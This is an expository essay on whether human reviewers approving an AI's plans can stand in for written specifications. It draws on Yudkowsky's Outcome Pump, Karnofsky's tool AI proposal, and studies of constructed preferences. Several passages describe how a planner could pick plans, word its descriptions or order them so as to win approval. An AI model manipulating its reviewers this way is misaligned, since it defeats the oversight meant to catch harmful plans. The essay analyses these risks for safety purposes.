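# Recognizing a bad outcome versus specifying good outcomes in advance

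## What does it mean to recognize a bad outcome without being able to specify a good one?

Plan approval is an arrangement in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system shows a human reviewer a plan and its predicted results, and acts only if the reviewer accepts them. The idea came up repeatedly in early debates about how to keep a very capable AI from doing harm. It is based on the observation that people seem to know a bad result when they see one, but do badly when they try to write down in advance everything a good result must contain. If that is right, designers can have the AI submit its plans for review instead of trying to put all of human judgment into its instructions.

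A specification is a rule for sorting acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones, written before its author has seen any plan. Recognition is a correct judgment of a particular outcome by someone who has seen it or a description of it. A reviewer who reads about a ruinous plan and likes it has not recognized the outcome, because the judgment is wrong.

### The Outcome Pump

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, contains a much-cited illustration of the gap. The essay describes a person in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is inside a burning building, and who owns a device called the Outcome Pump. The Pump contains a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs, so the user only sees that outcome happen, always within the laws of physics. The user specifies the outcome with a "future function", which gives each possible future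 a probability of being reset. The Pump has no mind and can't take instructions in English. The user holds up a photograph so that the scanners can identify the mother, then sets the function so that a reset becomes less likely the farther she gets from the center of the building.

The gas main explodes and throws the mother's body out of the building at great speed, which is what the function favors. If the user had also ruled out futures in which the building material scatters too widely, she would have fallen from a second-story window and broken her neck. Yudkowsky begins drafting a wish that would prevent more of these outcomes. It rules out explosions, walls crumbling so that the building no longer has boundaries, and waiting until the fire is over for a rescue worker to carry out the corpse, but nothing in the draft indicates where the list would end.

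The Pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. Every future function puts an enormous penalty on futures in which the user presses it, so the device should avoid anything that would upset the user that much. The button is meant to let the user react to a regrettable outcome instead of having to define one. In the story, the user has barely started to reach for the button when a burning beam falls and kills them. The reaction comes too late, after the explosion, and a dead user cannot press the button. A future in which the user is crushed before pressing it avoids the penalty, just as a future in which the user is content does.

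Yudkowsky remarks that as the patches pile up, the wish is turning into a "giant lookup table" of the user's judgments on every possible path through time. A lookup table stores an answer for each input instead of working the answers out. He compares this to a programmer who tries to teach a machine arithmetic by typing in that fifteen plus fifteen is thirty, that fifteen plus sixteen is thirty-one, and so on, without ever supplying addition. A person rules out blowing up a building with their mother inside because they foresee that she would die and don't want that, not because they carry around a ready-made statement that it is a bad idea. The patch records the answer but not the process that produced it, so the next strange future needs its own patch.

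The table would also have to cover far more than a few disasters. The user wants the mother alive and unburned, and preferably not traumatized by how she is rescued. Saving her at the cost of the family dog would be acceptable, though worse than saving both. Yudkowsky grants that the full table would be finite, because a brain is finite, but denies that it would be small. The user can't shorten it by including only the values that will turn out to matter, because nobody can tell beforehand which values those will be for a given path through time.

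In a May 2024 note at the head of the essay, he objects to readers who took it as a claim that a superintelligent machine could not understand or predict human values. He says his point was that those values are complex, so one would have to get a lot into whatever the machine *wants*. The essay therefore criticizes the short written wish but leaves open whether a machine could learn to predict a person's verdicts.

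The essay also depends on recognition for its effect. The failed wishes look foolish because readers see at once, without argument, that the explosion is a bad rescue. But Yudkowsky includes cases that readers can't judge immediately. He asks whether it would be worth destroying every copy of a Bach fugue to save the mother, and whether the answer changes if she has a terminal illness and eighteen months to live. He also asks whether a frozen head is a person. Someone can see such an outcome clearly and still not know what to think of it, so we should not assume that the outcomes a planner might propose will usually be as easy to judge as the explosion.

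### Moving the verdict before the act

The user of the Pump first learns about the gas main when it explodes. An obvious repair is to have the device announce the explosion in advance and wait. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested something like this in a 2011 exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and supporter of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. Tallinn had pointed to the essay on wishes as a reason for worry. Karnofsky accepted its analysis for an AI that sets out to bring about an outcome, but the AI he had in mind was "simply designed to report". He sketched it as a short program that predicts the outcome of each available action and scores it with a function built from the user's request. Its last line reports the best action to the user, where a more autonomous design would carry it out.

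The following year Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), gave the two designs the names that stuck. A "tool" calculates which action would maximize some parameter and summarizes the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate results and the other actions that scored well. An "agent" makes the same calculation and executes the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another.

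Karnofsky preferred tools because he distrusted anything fixed in advance. He asked his readers to suppose that the Singularity Institute had written a goal for a superintelligent AI, along with an apparently airtight argument that the goal was safe, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He still saw a greater than 90 percent chance of an outcome as bad as one from a hostile AI. He conceded that he had no tight argument for the figure, which he based on a general sense that complicated plans fail when no feedback corrects them along the way. A tool supplies that feedback before anything irreversible happens.

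Karnofsky's design keeps much of the Outcome Pump. His program still contains a scoring function, and that function is still somebody's attempt to capture a request. If the function is crude, the program might well rank the exploding gas main first. But the specification now only determines what a person looks at and no longer triggers action, so the person can read about the explosion, be appalled, and ask for something else.

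*Tools versus agents* (Stuart Armstrong, 2012) uses one example to illustrate the hope that people can recognize a bad outcome without being able to specify a good one. Someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering, and it finds two plans: kill all humans, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first, whereas a tool would list both and its owners would choose the second. Armstrong thought a real list would be much longer, with many pages of variations on killing and lobotomizing people, and might not include the good plans at all. He thought even that list would be useful, because its readers could then correct the program's understanding of what they meant. His main objection concerned the summaries people would rely on to choose a plan.

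The same device reappeared in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), this time for machines that act. According to Katja Grace's reading-group notes on the book, *Superintelligence 15* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes a "genie", which carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next, from a "sovereign", which pursues long-range objectives on its own. He suggests that either might have a preview function that describes what it will do before it does it. Plan approval is therefore possible even with a machine that can act, but the machine must pause after describing its plan, and someone must be able to prevent it from going ahead.

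By 2016 Yudkowsky had written a version of the arrangement into his own list of open problems. The setting is a "Task AGI", an advanced AI that carries out orders of limited scope; Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry on a reference site to which he contributed, counts it as an advantage of such a system that it can put questions to its user before and during the work. Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* (2016) then sets out what the user and the system must achieve between them:

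- (a) the system can identify outcomes in which it has fulfilled the task;
- (b) it can generate an acceptable plan for reaching one of them without bad side effects;
- (c) the user can verify, by asking further questions, that the plan really is acceptable.

Part (c) relies on recognition. Parts (a) and (b) require a good deal of communication beforehand, through training examples, answered questions and abstract instructions. This must include enough about the user's values for the system to have a general idea of which resulting worlds the user would find acceptable. A companion entry, Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, gives an example. A system with a general notion of human health, told to cure a patient's cancer, will propose to seal off the blood vessels it cuts while removing the tumor. A system without that notion would need more rounds of questions and answers to reach the same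 plan. So even in a scheme that ends with a human check, the designers want to eliminate most bad plans before the check begins.

None of this shows how much safety the check adds. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), his answer to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky complained that "just make suggestions" was only more English in place of mathematics that nobody had written. He argued that whoever chose such a design should understand, on a technical level, what routing plans through a human accomplishes. He admitted that he had thought a good deal about what one gains, and how much, when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but had not made much progress on saying it precisely.

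### Three premises

One way to make a start is to separate the things that have to be true. Write *p* for a plan and *o*(*p*) for the outcome that would follow if the system carried it out. Write *d*(*p*) for the description of the plan and its predicted results that the reviewer reads, and *v* for the reviewer's verdict on that description, yes or no. Let *A* be the set of outcomes that are acceptable by the reviewer's own standards. The arrangement protects people if a yes can be relied on:

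*if v(d(p)) = yes, then o(p) is in A.*

The case for it then has three premises.

1. People cannot write the standard in advance. No one can produce a rule *S* for which *S*(*o*) = yes exactly when *o* is in *A*, across all the outcomes that a capable planner could bring about.
2. People judge correctly what they are shown. When *d*(*p*) conveys everything about *o*(*p*) that bears on its acceptability, *v*(*d*(*p*)) = yes exactly when *o*(*p*) is in *A*.
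3. The description shows them what matters. If *o*(*p*) is in *A* and *o*(*q*) is not, then *d*(*p*) and *d*(*q*) differ, and they differ in a way that the reviewer can understand.

The first premise gives people a reason to want plan approval, since if it were false they could install the rule and skip the reviewer. Safety depends only on the second and third premises together. Yudkowsky's burning building example strongly supports the first premise and gives some support to the second, at least when the outcomes are obviously bad. It is no evidence for the third, because Yudkowsky tells his readers that the mother is dead and chooses his words so that they will see the harm.

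Yudkowsky came close to stating the third premise in the discussion under his reply. Karnofsky had proposed there that the program should print its plan in readable form and answer questions such as "What will be its effect on ___?". Yudkowsky answered that any language for describing effects must distinguish between outcomes that people value very differently. His example has two plans for getting a grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. If the system has no information that people value music, it has no reason to report the difference. It also can't report everything, because every action has a vast number of consequences and the reviewer would never finish reading. The same reply mentions the chess computer Deep Blue, which could justify a move only by producing a search tree of billions of positions. The third premise needs its last clause because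 no human could learn from such a tree why the move was good, even though the tree leaves nothing out.

The premise can also fail because it concerns what would actually happen, while the description contains only the system's predictions. When Karnofsky asked which function in his sketched program was cause for concern, Tallinn named the one that made the predictions. A reviewer may approve a clear and honest description of a harmless future and then get a different future.

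After a disaster, it can be hard to tell which premise failed. Suppose a reviewer approves the plan that loses the grandmother's music. If the description left the music out, the third premise failed, and a more careful reader would have done no better. If the description mentioned that "stored recordings" would be lost and the reviewer read past it, the second premise failed. A fuller description would fix an omission, but here it might have made things worse by giving the reviewer more to read past.

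Using *A* in the notation also tacitly assumes that the reviewer's standards already determine an answer for every outcome, which a verdict can match or miss. That seems right for the exploding building. It is much less obvious for the frozen head, where a person may have no view until someone asks, and may form a different one if the question is worded differently.

### Every possible plan, or only the plans shown

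It is easier to get the verdicts right than to get the rule right, even if both express the same standards, partly because each verdict has to cover only one case, while the rule has to cover all of them.

Suppose a planner searches a large set of plans and carries out the one whose outcome scores highest under a written rule. The rule can be accurate for nearly all of them and still lead to disaster, because a plan it badly overrates can get the highest score. If the rule badly overrates ten plans out of a million, it is right for 99.999 percent of them. A planner that chose at random would rarely pick one of the ten, but if one of them has the highest score, this planner picks it every time it runs.

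The distance rule in the Outcome Pump behaves this way. In the rescues that come to mind, such as a firefighter on the stairs or a ladder at the window, greater distance from the center of the building goes along with greater safety, so the rule looks sensible. But the explosion moves the mother farther than any of these rescues. A nuclear weapon, as Yudkowsky notes, would move her farther still, and an even more powerful device could throw her out of the Solar System. Widening the search gives the planner more chances to find a plan where the rule's error is large, rather than averaging the error out. A specification must therefore work for every plan the planner might reach, including plans its author never imagined, and people tend not to imagine plans they would find abhorrent.

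A reviewer has less to do. If the system shows five plans out of a million, the reviewer has to judge only those five correctly, and mistaken opinions about the other 999,995 do no harm on that occasion. The reviewer also doesn't have to imagine bad futures. To patch a wish, the user of the Pump has to think of a horrible future, recognize it as horrible and write a clause against it. Patching therefore already uses recognition, but only on futures the user thinks of. With plan approval, the machine supplies the futures, so the reviewer can reject one they hadn't thought of.

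This advantage shrinks as the number of plans grows. Karnofsky's procedure was to examine the output, adjust the program if the plan looked destructive, and repeat until the plan appeared safe and desirable. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves one bad plan in a hundred, and that these mistakes are independent. If the program produces ten bad plans in a row, the chance that the reviewer approves at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent. After a hundred bad plans, it is about 63 percent. The reviewer will eventually approve a bad plan unless the adjustments lead to an approved good one first.

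The way the system picks which plans to show is a more serious threat. The count above treats the reviewer's mistakes as accidents unrelated to where the search goes. But if the system chooses plans, or words its descriptions, by how likely the reviewer is to say yes, it is optimizing for the verdict *v* in place of the written rule *S*. The search may then well end up in a blind spot that the reviewer would almost never have met by chance, so the reviewer must again be right about everything the system could find. Yudkowsky made this argument in the discussion under the entry on Task AGI, in response to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who favored systems that act on predictions of what people would approve. Yudkowsky feared that a plan could kill people even though the system had correctly predicted they would accept it.

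Karnofsky saw the need to keep the reporting separate from the maximizing. In his 2012 proposal, a fixed algorithm with no goal of its own prints the plan and answers questions, so no part of the program has an incentive to get the plan approved. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build it. He argued that a system explaining an alien and superhuman plan to a person would probably have to reason about which statements lead to understanding and which to misunderstanding, and it would then be choosing its words for their effect on the reader. He thought the separation would "at the least be hard", though he did not claim to have shown that it was impossible in general.

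## Why can people judge outcomes by standards they cannot write down?

The case for plan approval assumes that reviewers have standards, even though they can't write them out in full. There are three common explanations for this. One is oversight, where people leave a clause out of a rule because they never think of the plan it would forbid. Another is tacit knowledge, which a person uses correctly but can't put fully into words. The third is that people may have no settled view of many outcomes until they face them, and then form what psychologists call a constructed preference. All three probably happen, sometimes in the same person, but they give a designer different reasons to trust a reviewer's verdict.

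### Plans that never come to mind

People tend not to think of plans they would find abhorrent, and Yudkowsky gives an example from biology. Some early biologists expected that selection for small populations would produce animals that held back from breeding, because they thought only of solutions they would have used themselves. When experimenters imposed this selection in the laboratory, they got cannibalism, especially of immature females. The result makes sense in hindsight, since a cannibal leaves more offspring than an animal that gives up chances to breed.

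The biologists could judge cannibalism perfectly well once they saw it. Discarding awful ideas before noticing them is a useful habit for people making their own plans, but it works against them when they write rules for a planner that lacks the habit.

In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) discuss the problem for automated planning, in which software searches for a series of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. It is a position paper with no experiments. They define a side effect as any change in the real world that a plan causes and the goal did not explicitly call for. In the past, the same person usually wrote both the goal and the model, the program's description of the world and of what each action does. Writing the model forced that person to think about everything in it. If the program learns its model from data,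 the person who writes the goal may have little idea what the model contains.

Klassen and colleagues list six ways a goal can be left incomplete. Three of them look easy to repair by showing the plan to the person who specified the goal. That person may not realize that a robot crossing the room could break a vase. They may not know that the model has a term for vases, so they don't use it. Or they may have no training and expect the machine to respect common-sense limits, as another human would. In each case, a description that mentions the broken vase should be enough for them to reject the plan.

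The other three are harder. Someone who misunderstands a term in the model, such as how little an object must be to count as "small", could misread the plan's description for the same reason. If the model has no term for the side effect, or wrongly treats it as impossible, the predicted results will leave it out, and the reviewer will catch it only by knowing something about the world that the model does not contain. Klassen and colleagues think a reviewer could sometimes do this. They discuss an earlier proposal to have the planner generate varied plans for a user to pick from, and note that a knowledgeable user might steer away from a side effect the model can't represent. They add that picking a plan may take more effort than people can always spare.

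Of the three explanations, oversight is the most favorable to plan approval. The person already had the standard before seeing the plan, and it is often easy to state. They could have said "Don't break the vase" but needed a reason to think of it. If oversight is the explanation, designers also have a reason to show reviewers widely different plans, because ten different routes across the room will remind reviewers of more missing instructions than ten variations on one route.

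### Knowing more than one can tell

People can often judge a case in front of them with confidence and still be unable to say what the judgment rests on. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. His example was that most people can pick out a familiar face from a thousand others but can't explain how. Polanyi added that the police could draw out some of this knowledge by showing a witness a collection of noses, mouths and other features to choose from. A witness who can't describe a nose may still recognize it. The police end up with a fair likeness, though the witness can't say how they matched the pictures to the memory.

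The best-known legal example comes from *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), in which the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a theater manager's conviction for showing an allegedly obscene French film. Justice Potter Stewart believed the Constitution allowed states to ban only hard-core pornography. He declined to define the term and doubted he could do so intelligibly. "I know it when I see it," he wrote, and added that this film was not hard-core pornography.

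Stewart admitted that he had no definition, but the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people who do offer reasons are often guessing. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, they wrote that their subjects had "little or no introspective access to higher order cognitive processes". People can observe the contents of their minds, such as feelings, but not the processes that produce them. *People confabulate with high confidence* (2021) describes experiments on "choice blindness" that fit this view. Participants choose the more attractive of two faces and then justify the choice. On some trials, the experimenters trick them into thinking they chose the other face, and they explain why that one is more attractive.

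If reviewers' explanations are unreliable in this way, a rule built from them could produce different verdicts from the reviewers' own. Asking for explanations might even change the reviewers' verdicts. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, tested this by comparing 49 college students' opinions of strawberry jams with those of experts. *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an MIT Press Reader excerpt from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, describes the procedure. The students tasted five jams, which the experimenters had picked to cover a range of quality as judged by trained tasters. Half of the students then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about their choice of a major. Then everyone rated the jams.

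Among students who had written about their majors, the correlation between their ranking of the jams and the experts' ranking was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Among students who had analyzed the jams, it was 0.11. Wilson and Schooler concluded that analyzing reasons can draw people's attention to poor criteria, which they then use to make their choices. For instance, a student can easily write that a jam is chunky even if the chunks had little to do with their first reaction.

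In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analyzed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Rating all the attributes seemed to make students' judgments more moderate, so they distinguished less sharply between courses. This should worry anyone designing a review procedure, because the obvious ways to make reviewers careful are to require written justifications and checklists.

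The evidence from the jam experiment is weaker than its fame suggests. Newell and Shanks point out that the students' ratings closely matched their written reasons, so the students knew what their ratings were based on. Most of them also tasted all five jams before writing anything and may have mixed up the tastes. In an early version, participants who wrote their reasons right after each jam agreed better with the experts, but there were only five of them. Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009), in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*, found no significant difference when people gave reasons before rating their options.

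Someone who prefers the jam that experts dislike has not made a mistake, so expert opinion is a questionable measure of people's choices. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) conceded this in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* and ran an experiment that used people's own later satisfaction instead. Forty-three women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous pictures. About half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest answered questions about their studies and career plans. Each woman then picked a poster to keep while no one was watching.

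Twenty of the 21 women who had not analyzed the posters took one of the paintings, compared with only 14 of the 22 who had. An average of 25 days later, the experimenters phoned to ask whether the women still had their posters, had hung them up, planned to keep them and liked them, and how much money they would want for them. The women who had analyzed the posters were less satisfied overall, although they had liked their chosen posters just as much when they chose them. Wilson and colleagues think that giving reasons had temporarily changed these women's opinions, and that their original way of judging art later returned.

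None of this means a reviewer should stop thinking and trust a gut feeling. A well-known study in *Science* made that kind of claim about complex choices, reporting that 60 percent of people picked the best of four imaginary cars after being distracted by anagrams, against 25 percent of those who deliberated. Newell and Shanks failed to replicate the basic effect, and they describe a later experiment with almost 400 participants in which about 60 percent picked the best option whether they deliberated or not.

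*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) more directly challenges the claim that people don't know their own reasons. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or movies that varied on nine attributes, such as size and traffic, or plot and dialog. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The correlation between the reported weights and those estimated from their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of movies. Reporting the weights was easy for participants who had relied on a single attribute, but without them the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Other people who had seen all of a participant's choices were less accurate about the weights, so participants were probably doing more than inferring their reasons from their own behavior.

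These findings weaken the idea that people mostly don't know their own standards. However, the researchers supplied the nine attributes, whereas someone writing a specification has to come up with the attributes as well as weigh them. A person might know exactly how much size and traffic matter to them in a home and still forget to mention that it must be safe to live in.

Tacit knowledge probably matters more for unusual cases than for ordinary ones. Psychologists have found that people sometimes make strong moral judgments that they cannot convincingly justify, which is called moral dumbfounding. A commentary printed with Newell and Shanks's *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014) argues that such responses to hard or marginal cases are weak evidence about everyday moral reasoning. This seems a fair objection to a general theory of moral judgment, but it offers less reassurance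 about plan approval, because a powerful planner may well propose things that no one has had to consider before.

If a reviewer's knowledge is tacit, they can be right to reject a plan even when their stated reason is wrong or missing. A procedure that lets reviewers stop a plan only when they can justify doing so would waste some of that knowledge. But a rejection without a correct reason makes it hard to know how to change the instructions. A reviewer who simply forgot an instruction can add it, while one who only knows that something is wrong may add an instruction about the wrong feature of the plan. The next plan could then comply and still contain whatever caused the unease.

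### Preferences formed during the choice

Oversight and tacit knowledge both assume that a standard exists before the reviewer sees the plan. A series of gambling experiments casts doubt on that. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 male students which bet they would rather play in each of several pairs. One pair was:

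- a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1;
- a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2.

The bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 for the safe one (0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1) and $3.94 for the long shot (0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2).

About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time. They imagined owning a ticket for each and named the lowest price they would sell it for. If each bet had a fixed value for a student, he should have put the higher price on the bet he had chosen. Yet 127 of the 173 students priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Carelessness would have produced mistakes in both directions, but 144 students never chose the long shot and then priced the safe bet higher. The students were not indifferent between the bets either, since they reported equally strong preferences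 whether or not they later reversed them.

Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the reversals by how people work out their answers. Someone naming a price starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it downward for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point. A second experiment with 49 pairs supported this explanation. The amount people could win affected only the prices they named, and the amount they could lose affected only their choices.

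Higher stakes and a chance to reconsider did not remove the effect. In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money. They chose between the bets and priced them three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to think again before the last round. When they chose the safe bet, they still priced the long shot higher about 56 percent of the time. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) then reported a version of the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where a professional dealer ran the game and 44 volunteers played with their own money. The players chose the safer of two favorable bets 229 times and priced the other one higher in 185 of those cases, or 81 percent.

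Slovic drew the general conclusion in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often work out a preference when asked for it rather than recall one they already have, and that how they do so depends on the question. This differs from a framing effect, in which the wording of the description changes the answer, because Lichtenstein and Slovic's students saw the same odds and dollar amounts both times. By analogy, a reviewer who picks plan A over plan B might give B the higher score when rating each plan separately, even if the descriptions were complete and the reviewer read every word.

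Software developers face an everyday version of this problem when they ask clients what they want from a program. The software engineer Barry Boehm used the abbreviation IKIWISI for the clients' answer, "I'll know it when I see it". Boehm thought that the requirements for interactive software tend to emerge as people use it, so developers should show clients working prototypes early instead of demanding a complete list of requirements at the start. The answer is almost the same as Stewart's phrase, but a client who gives it may already have a standard they can't state, or may only form one while trying the prototype.

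For *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals use a tool for building automatic checks on a language model's answers. By default, the model picked out up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets and wrote a sentence about each one. The participants marked some of the answers good or bad, and the tool selected checks that agreed with their marks. They needed criteria to grade the answers, but they worked out those criteria partly by grading. The researchers call the resulting changes "criteria drift".

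Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answers. They seem to have simply overlooked these criteria at first, since they would presumably have objected to such answers all along if anyone had mentioned them. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had started with the rule that every entity in an answer must be a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most of them be proper nouns. They seem to have relaxed the rule to suit what the model could do, which makes it hard to argue that grading uncovered what they had wanted from the beginning.

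Everyone wanted hashtags kept out of the answers, but a tweet containing "#Nike" could lead the model to list "Nike" without the symbol. One participant wanted Nike left out altogether, while another wanted it listed. The first settled on this reading only after grading several answers, and may have held it tacitly all along or only just formed it. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said a third participant, who was unsure what the rule should be.

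This was a small study of a minor task, and participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with another hour or two, because participants were adapting them to the answers, and new answers would keep coming. They compare the participants to judges and cite the legal scholar Paul Gewirtz, who defended Stewart's remark. Gewirtz thought that a judge can reasonably give the best answer available now and keep thinking about the question. But a court can overrule itself later, whereas a reviewer who approves an irreversible plan may change their mind only when the plan can no longer be stopped.

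### What would make a verdict correct?

In the previous section's notation, a verdict *v*(*d*(*p*)) is correct if it matches *A*, the set of outcomes acceptable by the reviewer's own standards. This definition holds despite oversight and tacit knowledge, because the reviewer's standards determine what belongs in *A* before the plan appears, even if nobody could list its members.

When reviewers construct their preferences as they answer, their verdict depends on both the description *d*(*p*) and the circumstances *c* in which they read it, including the form of the question and the plans they have already seen. We should therefore write the verdict as *v*(*d*(*p*), *c*). If the verdict is yes in some circumstances and no in others, we can't call either one correct until we have said which circumstances count.

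Some people would say the problem is less deep than this, because people have stable values and odd circumstances merely get in the way of expressing them. Lichtenstein and Slovic themselves wrote in 1972 that the strain of combining different kinds of information can push a decision maker into strategies "that do an injustice to his underlying system of values". On this view, the inflated price for the long shot is an arithmetic error, not evidence of what the player values. The poster experiment offers some support, since people's original taste seemed to return within weeks. So does later work on the car choices, in which participants rated how much each feature of a car mattered to them. Most chose the car that their own ratings favored, whether they had deliberated, been distracted or answered at once.

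The gambling experiments also used pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs, so it mattered little which one a person took. I see no evidence in these studies that the form of the question would matter when an outcome is terrible. For example, they don't show that someone who chooses a rescue in which their mother survives over one in which she dies might reverse that preference when rating each rescue separately.

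The belief that people have stable values is harder to defend for close calls and unfamiliar cases. Yudkowsky may be right that a finite table could hold all of a person's judgments, but the table would have to record how those judgments change with the order in which the person sees the plans and how the question is asked. So even if such a table could exist, the person may not be judging by a single standard.

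One way to repair the definition is to count an outcome as acceptable only if the reviewer would accept a full and accurate description of it in each of a set of fair circumstances. The reviewer might see the plans in several orders, choose between them as well as rate them, and come back to them after a delay. Outcomes the reviewer accepts every time belong in *A*. A cautious designer would leave out those the reviewer accepts only some of the time, though this would mean rejecting some plans that people would have been happy with.

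This amounts to asking for the verdict that survives reflection, but the kind of reflection matters. The poster experiment suggests that writing down reasons can produce a preference that people later abandon. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, likewise reported that too much thinking made preferences less consistent. For plans that can wait, a second verdict some weeks later may be a better test than a longer justification on the day.

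The planner also should not control the circumstances in which its plans are judged. Two of Shankar's participants relaxed their rule about proper nouns after seeing what the model produced, though nobody was trying to make them. A system that chose the order of its plans to win approval could show a reviewer a long run of poor ones and then a slightly better one that the reviewer would have rejected at the start. It could do this while describing every plan accurately. Shuffling the plans would make this harder, as would giving the last one to a second reviewer who had not seen the others.

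## Is a bad outcome easier to recognize than a good one?

People who favor plan approval usually contrast recognizing a bad outcome with specifying a good one. These tasks differ in whether the outcome is bad or good, and also in timing, because a person recognizes an outcome after seeing it but specifies one beforehand. Either difference might explain why recognizing a bad outcome seems easier. A table of all four combinations, using the earlier example of the burning building, separates the two differences.

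| | Bad outcomes | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Recognize** | Notice that the proposed rescue would kill the mother | Judge that the proposed rescue is acceptable |
| **Specify** | Write a rule in advance that excludes every unacceptable rescue | Write a rule in advance that describes an acceptable rescue |

Forgotten instructions and tacit knowledge explain why recognizing an outcome (the top row) is easier than specifying one in advance (the bottom row). Both apply to good outcomes as well as bad ones. For example, someone who can't define a comfortable chair can still tell when they are sitting in one.

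The bottom row offers little help to a designer who would rather list prohibitions than describe good outcomes. Yudkowsky's wisher tried this by ruling out explosions and crumbling walls, but he never finished the list. If every outcome is either acceptable or unacceptable, a complete rule for one kind is also a complete rule for the other, so neither can be easier to write. Likewise, a reviewer who recognizes every bad outcome and raises no false alarms has also recognized every good one.

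If bad outcomes are easier to recognize than good ones, the reason must therefore be that people have only partial knowledge. They may know some features that are enough to make an outcome bad without knowing any that are enough to make it good. For example, the rescue has failed if the mother dies, but it may still be unacceptable if she lives, because the plan might have killed the neighbors.

### One defect is enough to reject

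Let D₁, D₂, …, Dₙ be all the defects that would each make an outcome unacceptable whatever else it contained. Leaving aside outcomes that are bad only because many small costs add up:

*o(p) is unacceptable if it has at least one of D₁, …, Dₙ;*

*o(p) is acceptable if it has none of them.*

A reviewer who finds one such defect can justifiably reject the plan without understanding the rest of it or having an opinion about what a better one would look like. To justify approving it, the reviewer needs good grounds for thinking it has no such defects, including ones they have never thought of. The next section explains how complexity theory makes precise this difference between showing that something exists and showing that nothing of the kind does.

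A defect justifies rejecting an outcome by itself only if no benefit could make up for it. The user in Yudkowsky's example would accept losing the family dog if that were necessary to save the mother, so a reviewer who stopped reading at the dog's death would reject a good plan. For lesser defects, the reviewer has to weigh the whole outcome, and rejecting it takes almost as much work as approving it.

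Being able to reject plans easily doesn't help much with safety, because the system acts on the plans people approve. The claim that people can recognize bad outcomes could mean that they are usually right when they reject a plan, or that they reject a plan when it is bad. Plan approval needs the second, because a reviewer can be right about nearly every plan they reject and still approve bad ones.

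Suppose a reviewer catches 90 percent of bad plans and wrongly rejects 10 percent of acceptable ones. The system shows them 1,000 plans, of which 900 are bad, as might happen with a long list like Armstrong's. The reviewer rejects 810 bad plans and 10 acceptable ones, so almost 99 percent of the rejections are correct. They also approve 90 bad plans and 90 acceptable ones, so half of the approved plans are bad. If only 100 of the 1,000 plans were bad, about 1 percent of the plans they approved would be bad. The same reviewer's approvals are therefore much more reliable when most of the bad plans have already been removed.

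Even a few bad plans are too many for this reviewer if one mistake is a disaster. If their errors are independent, the chance that they let at least one of 50 bad plans through is

*1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5 percent.*

A reviewer who catches 90 percent of bad plans would, on average, approve five out of 50 bad plans. To keep the chance of approving any of them below 5 percent, the reviewer would have to catch about 99.9 percent of bad plans.

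Plans with several unrelated defects are easier to stop than plans with one. If a plan has three, and the reviewer has a 90 percent chance of noticing each, they will miss all three only once in a thousand times. The flawed plans that get through will therefore tend to have a single flaw and look much like good plans. A reviewer who remembers how obvious the rejected plans were could easily become too confident about the ones they approved.

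### Evils and ideals

Several political philosophers have argued that people can agree on what is bad more easily than on what is best. In *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 address in Brussels, Karl Popper advised reformers to work against definite evils such as poverty and disease instead of designing a wholly good society. He thought people could agree fairly easily on the most intolerable evils because some people are suffering from them now, and others meet these people every day and can hear from them what it is like. But we know ideal goods, he said, "only from our dreams and from the dreams of our poets and prophets".

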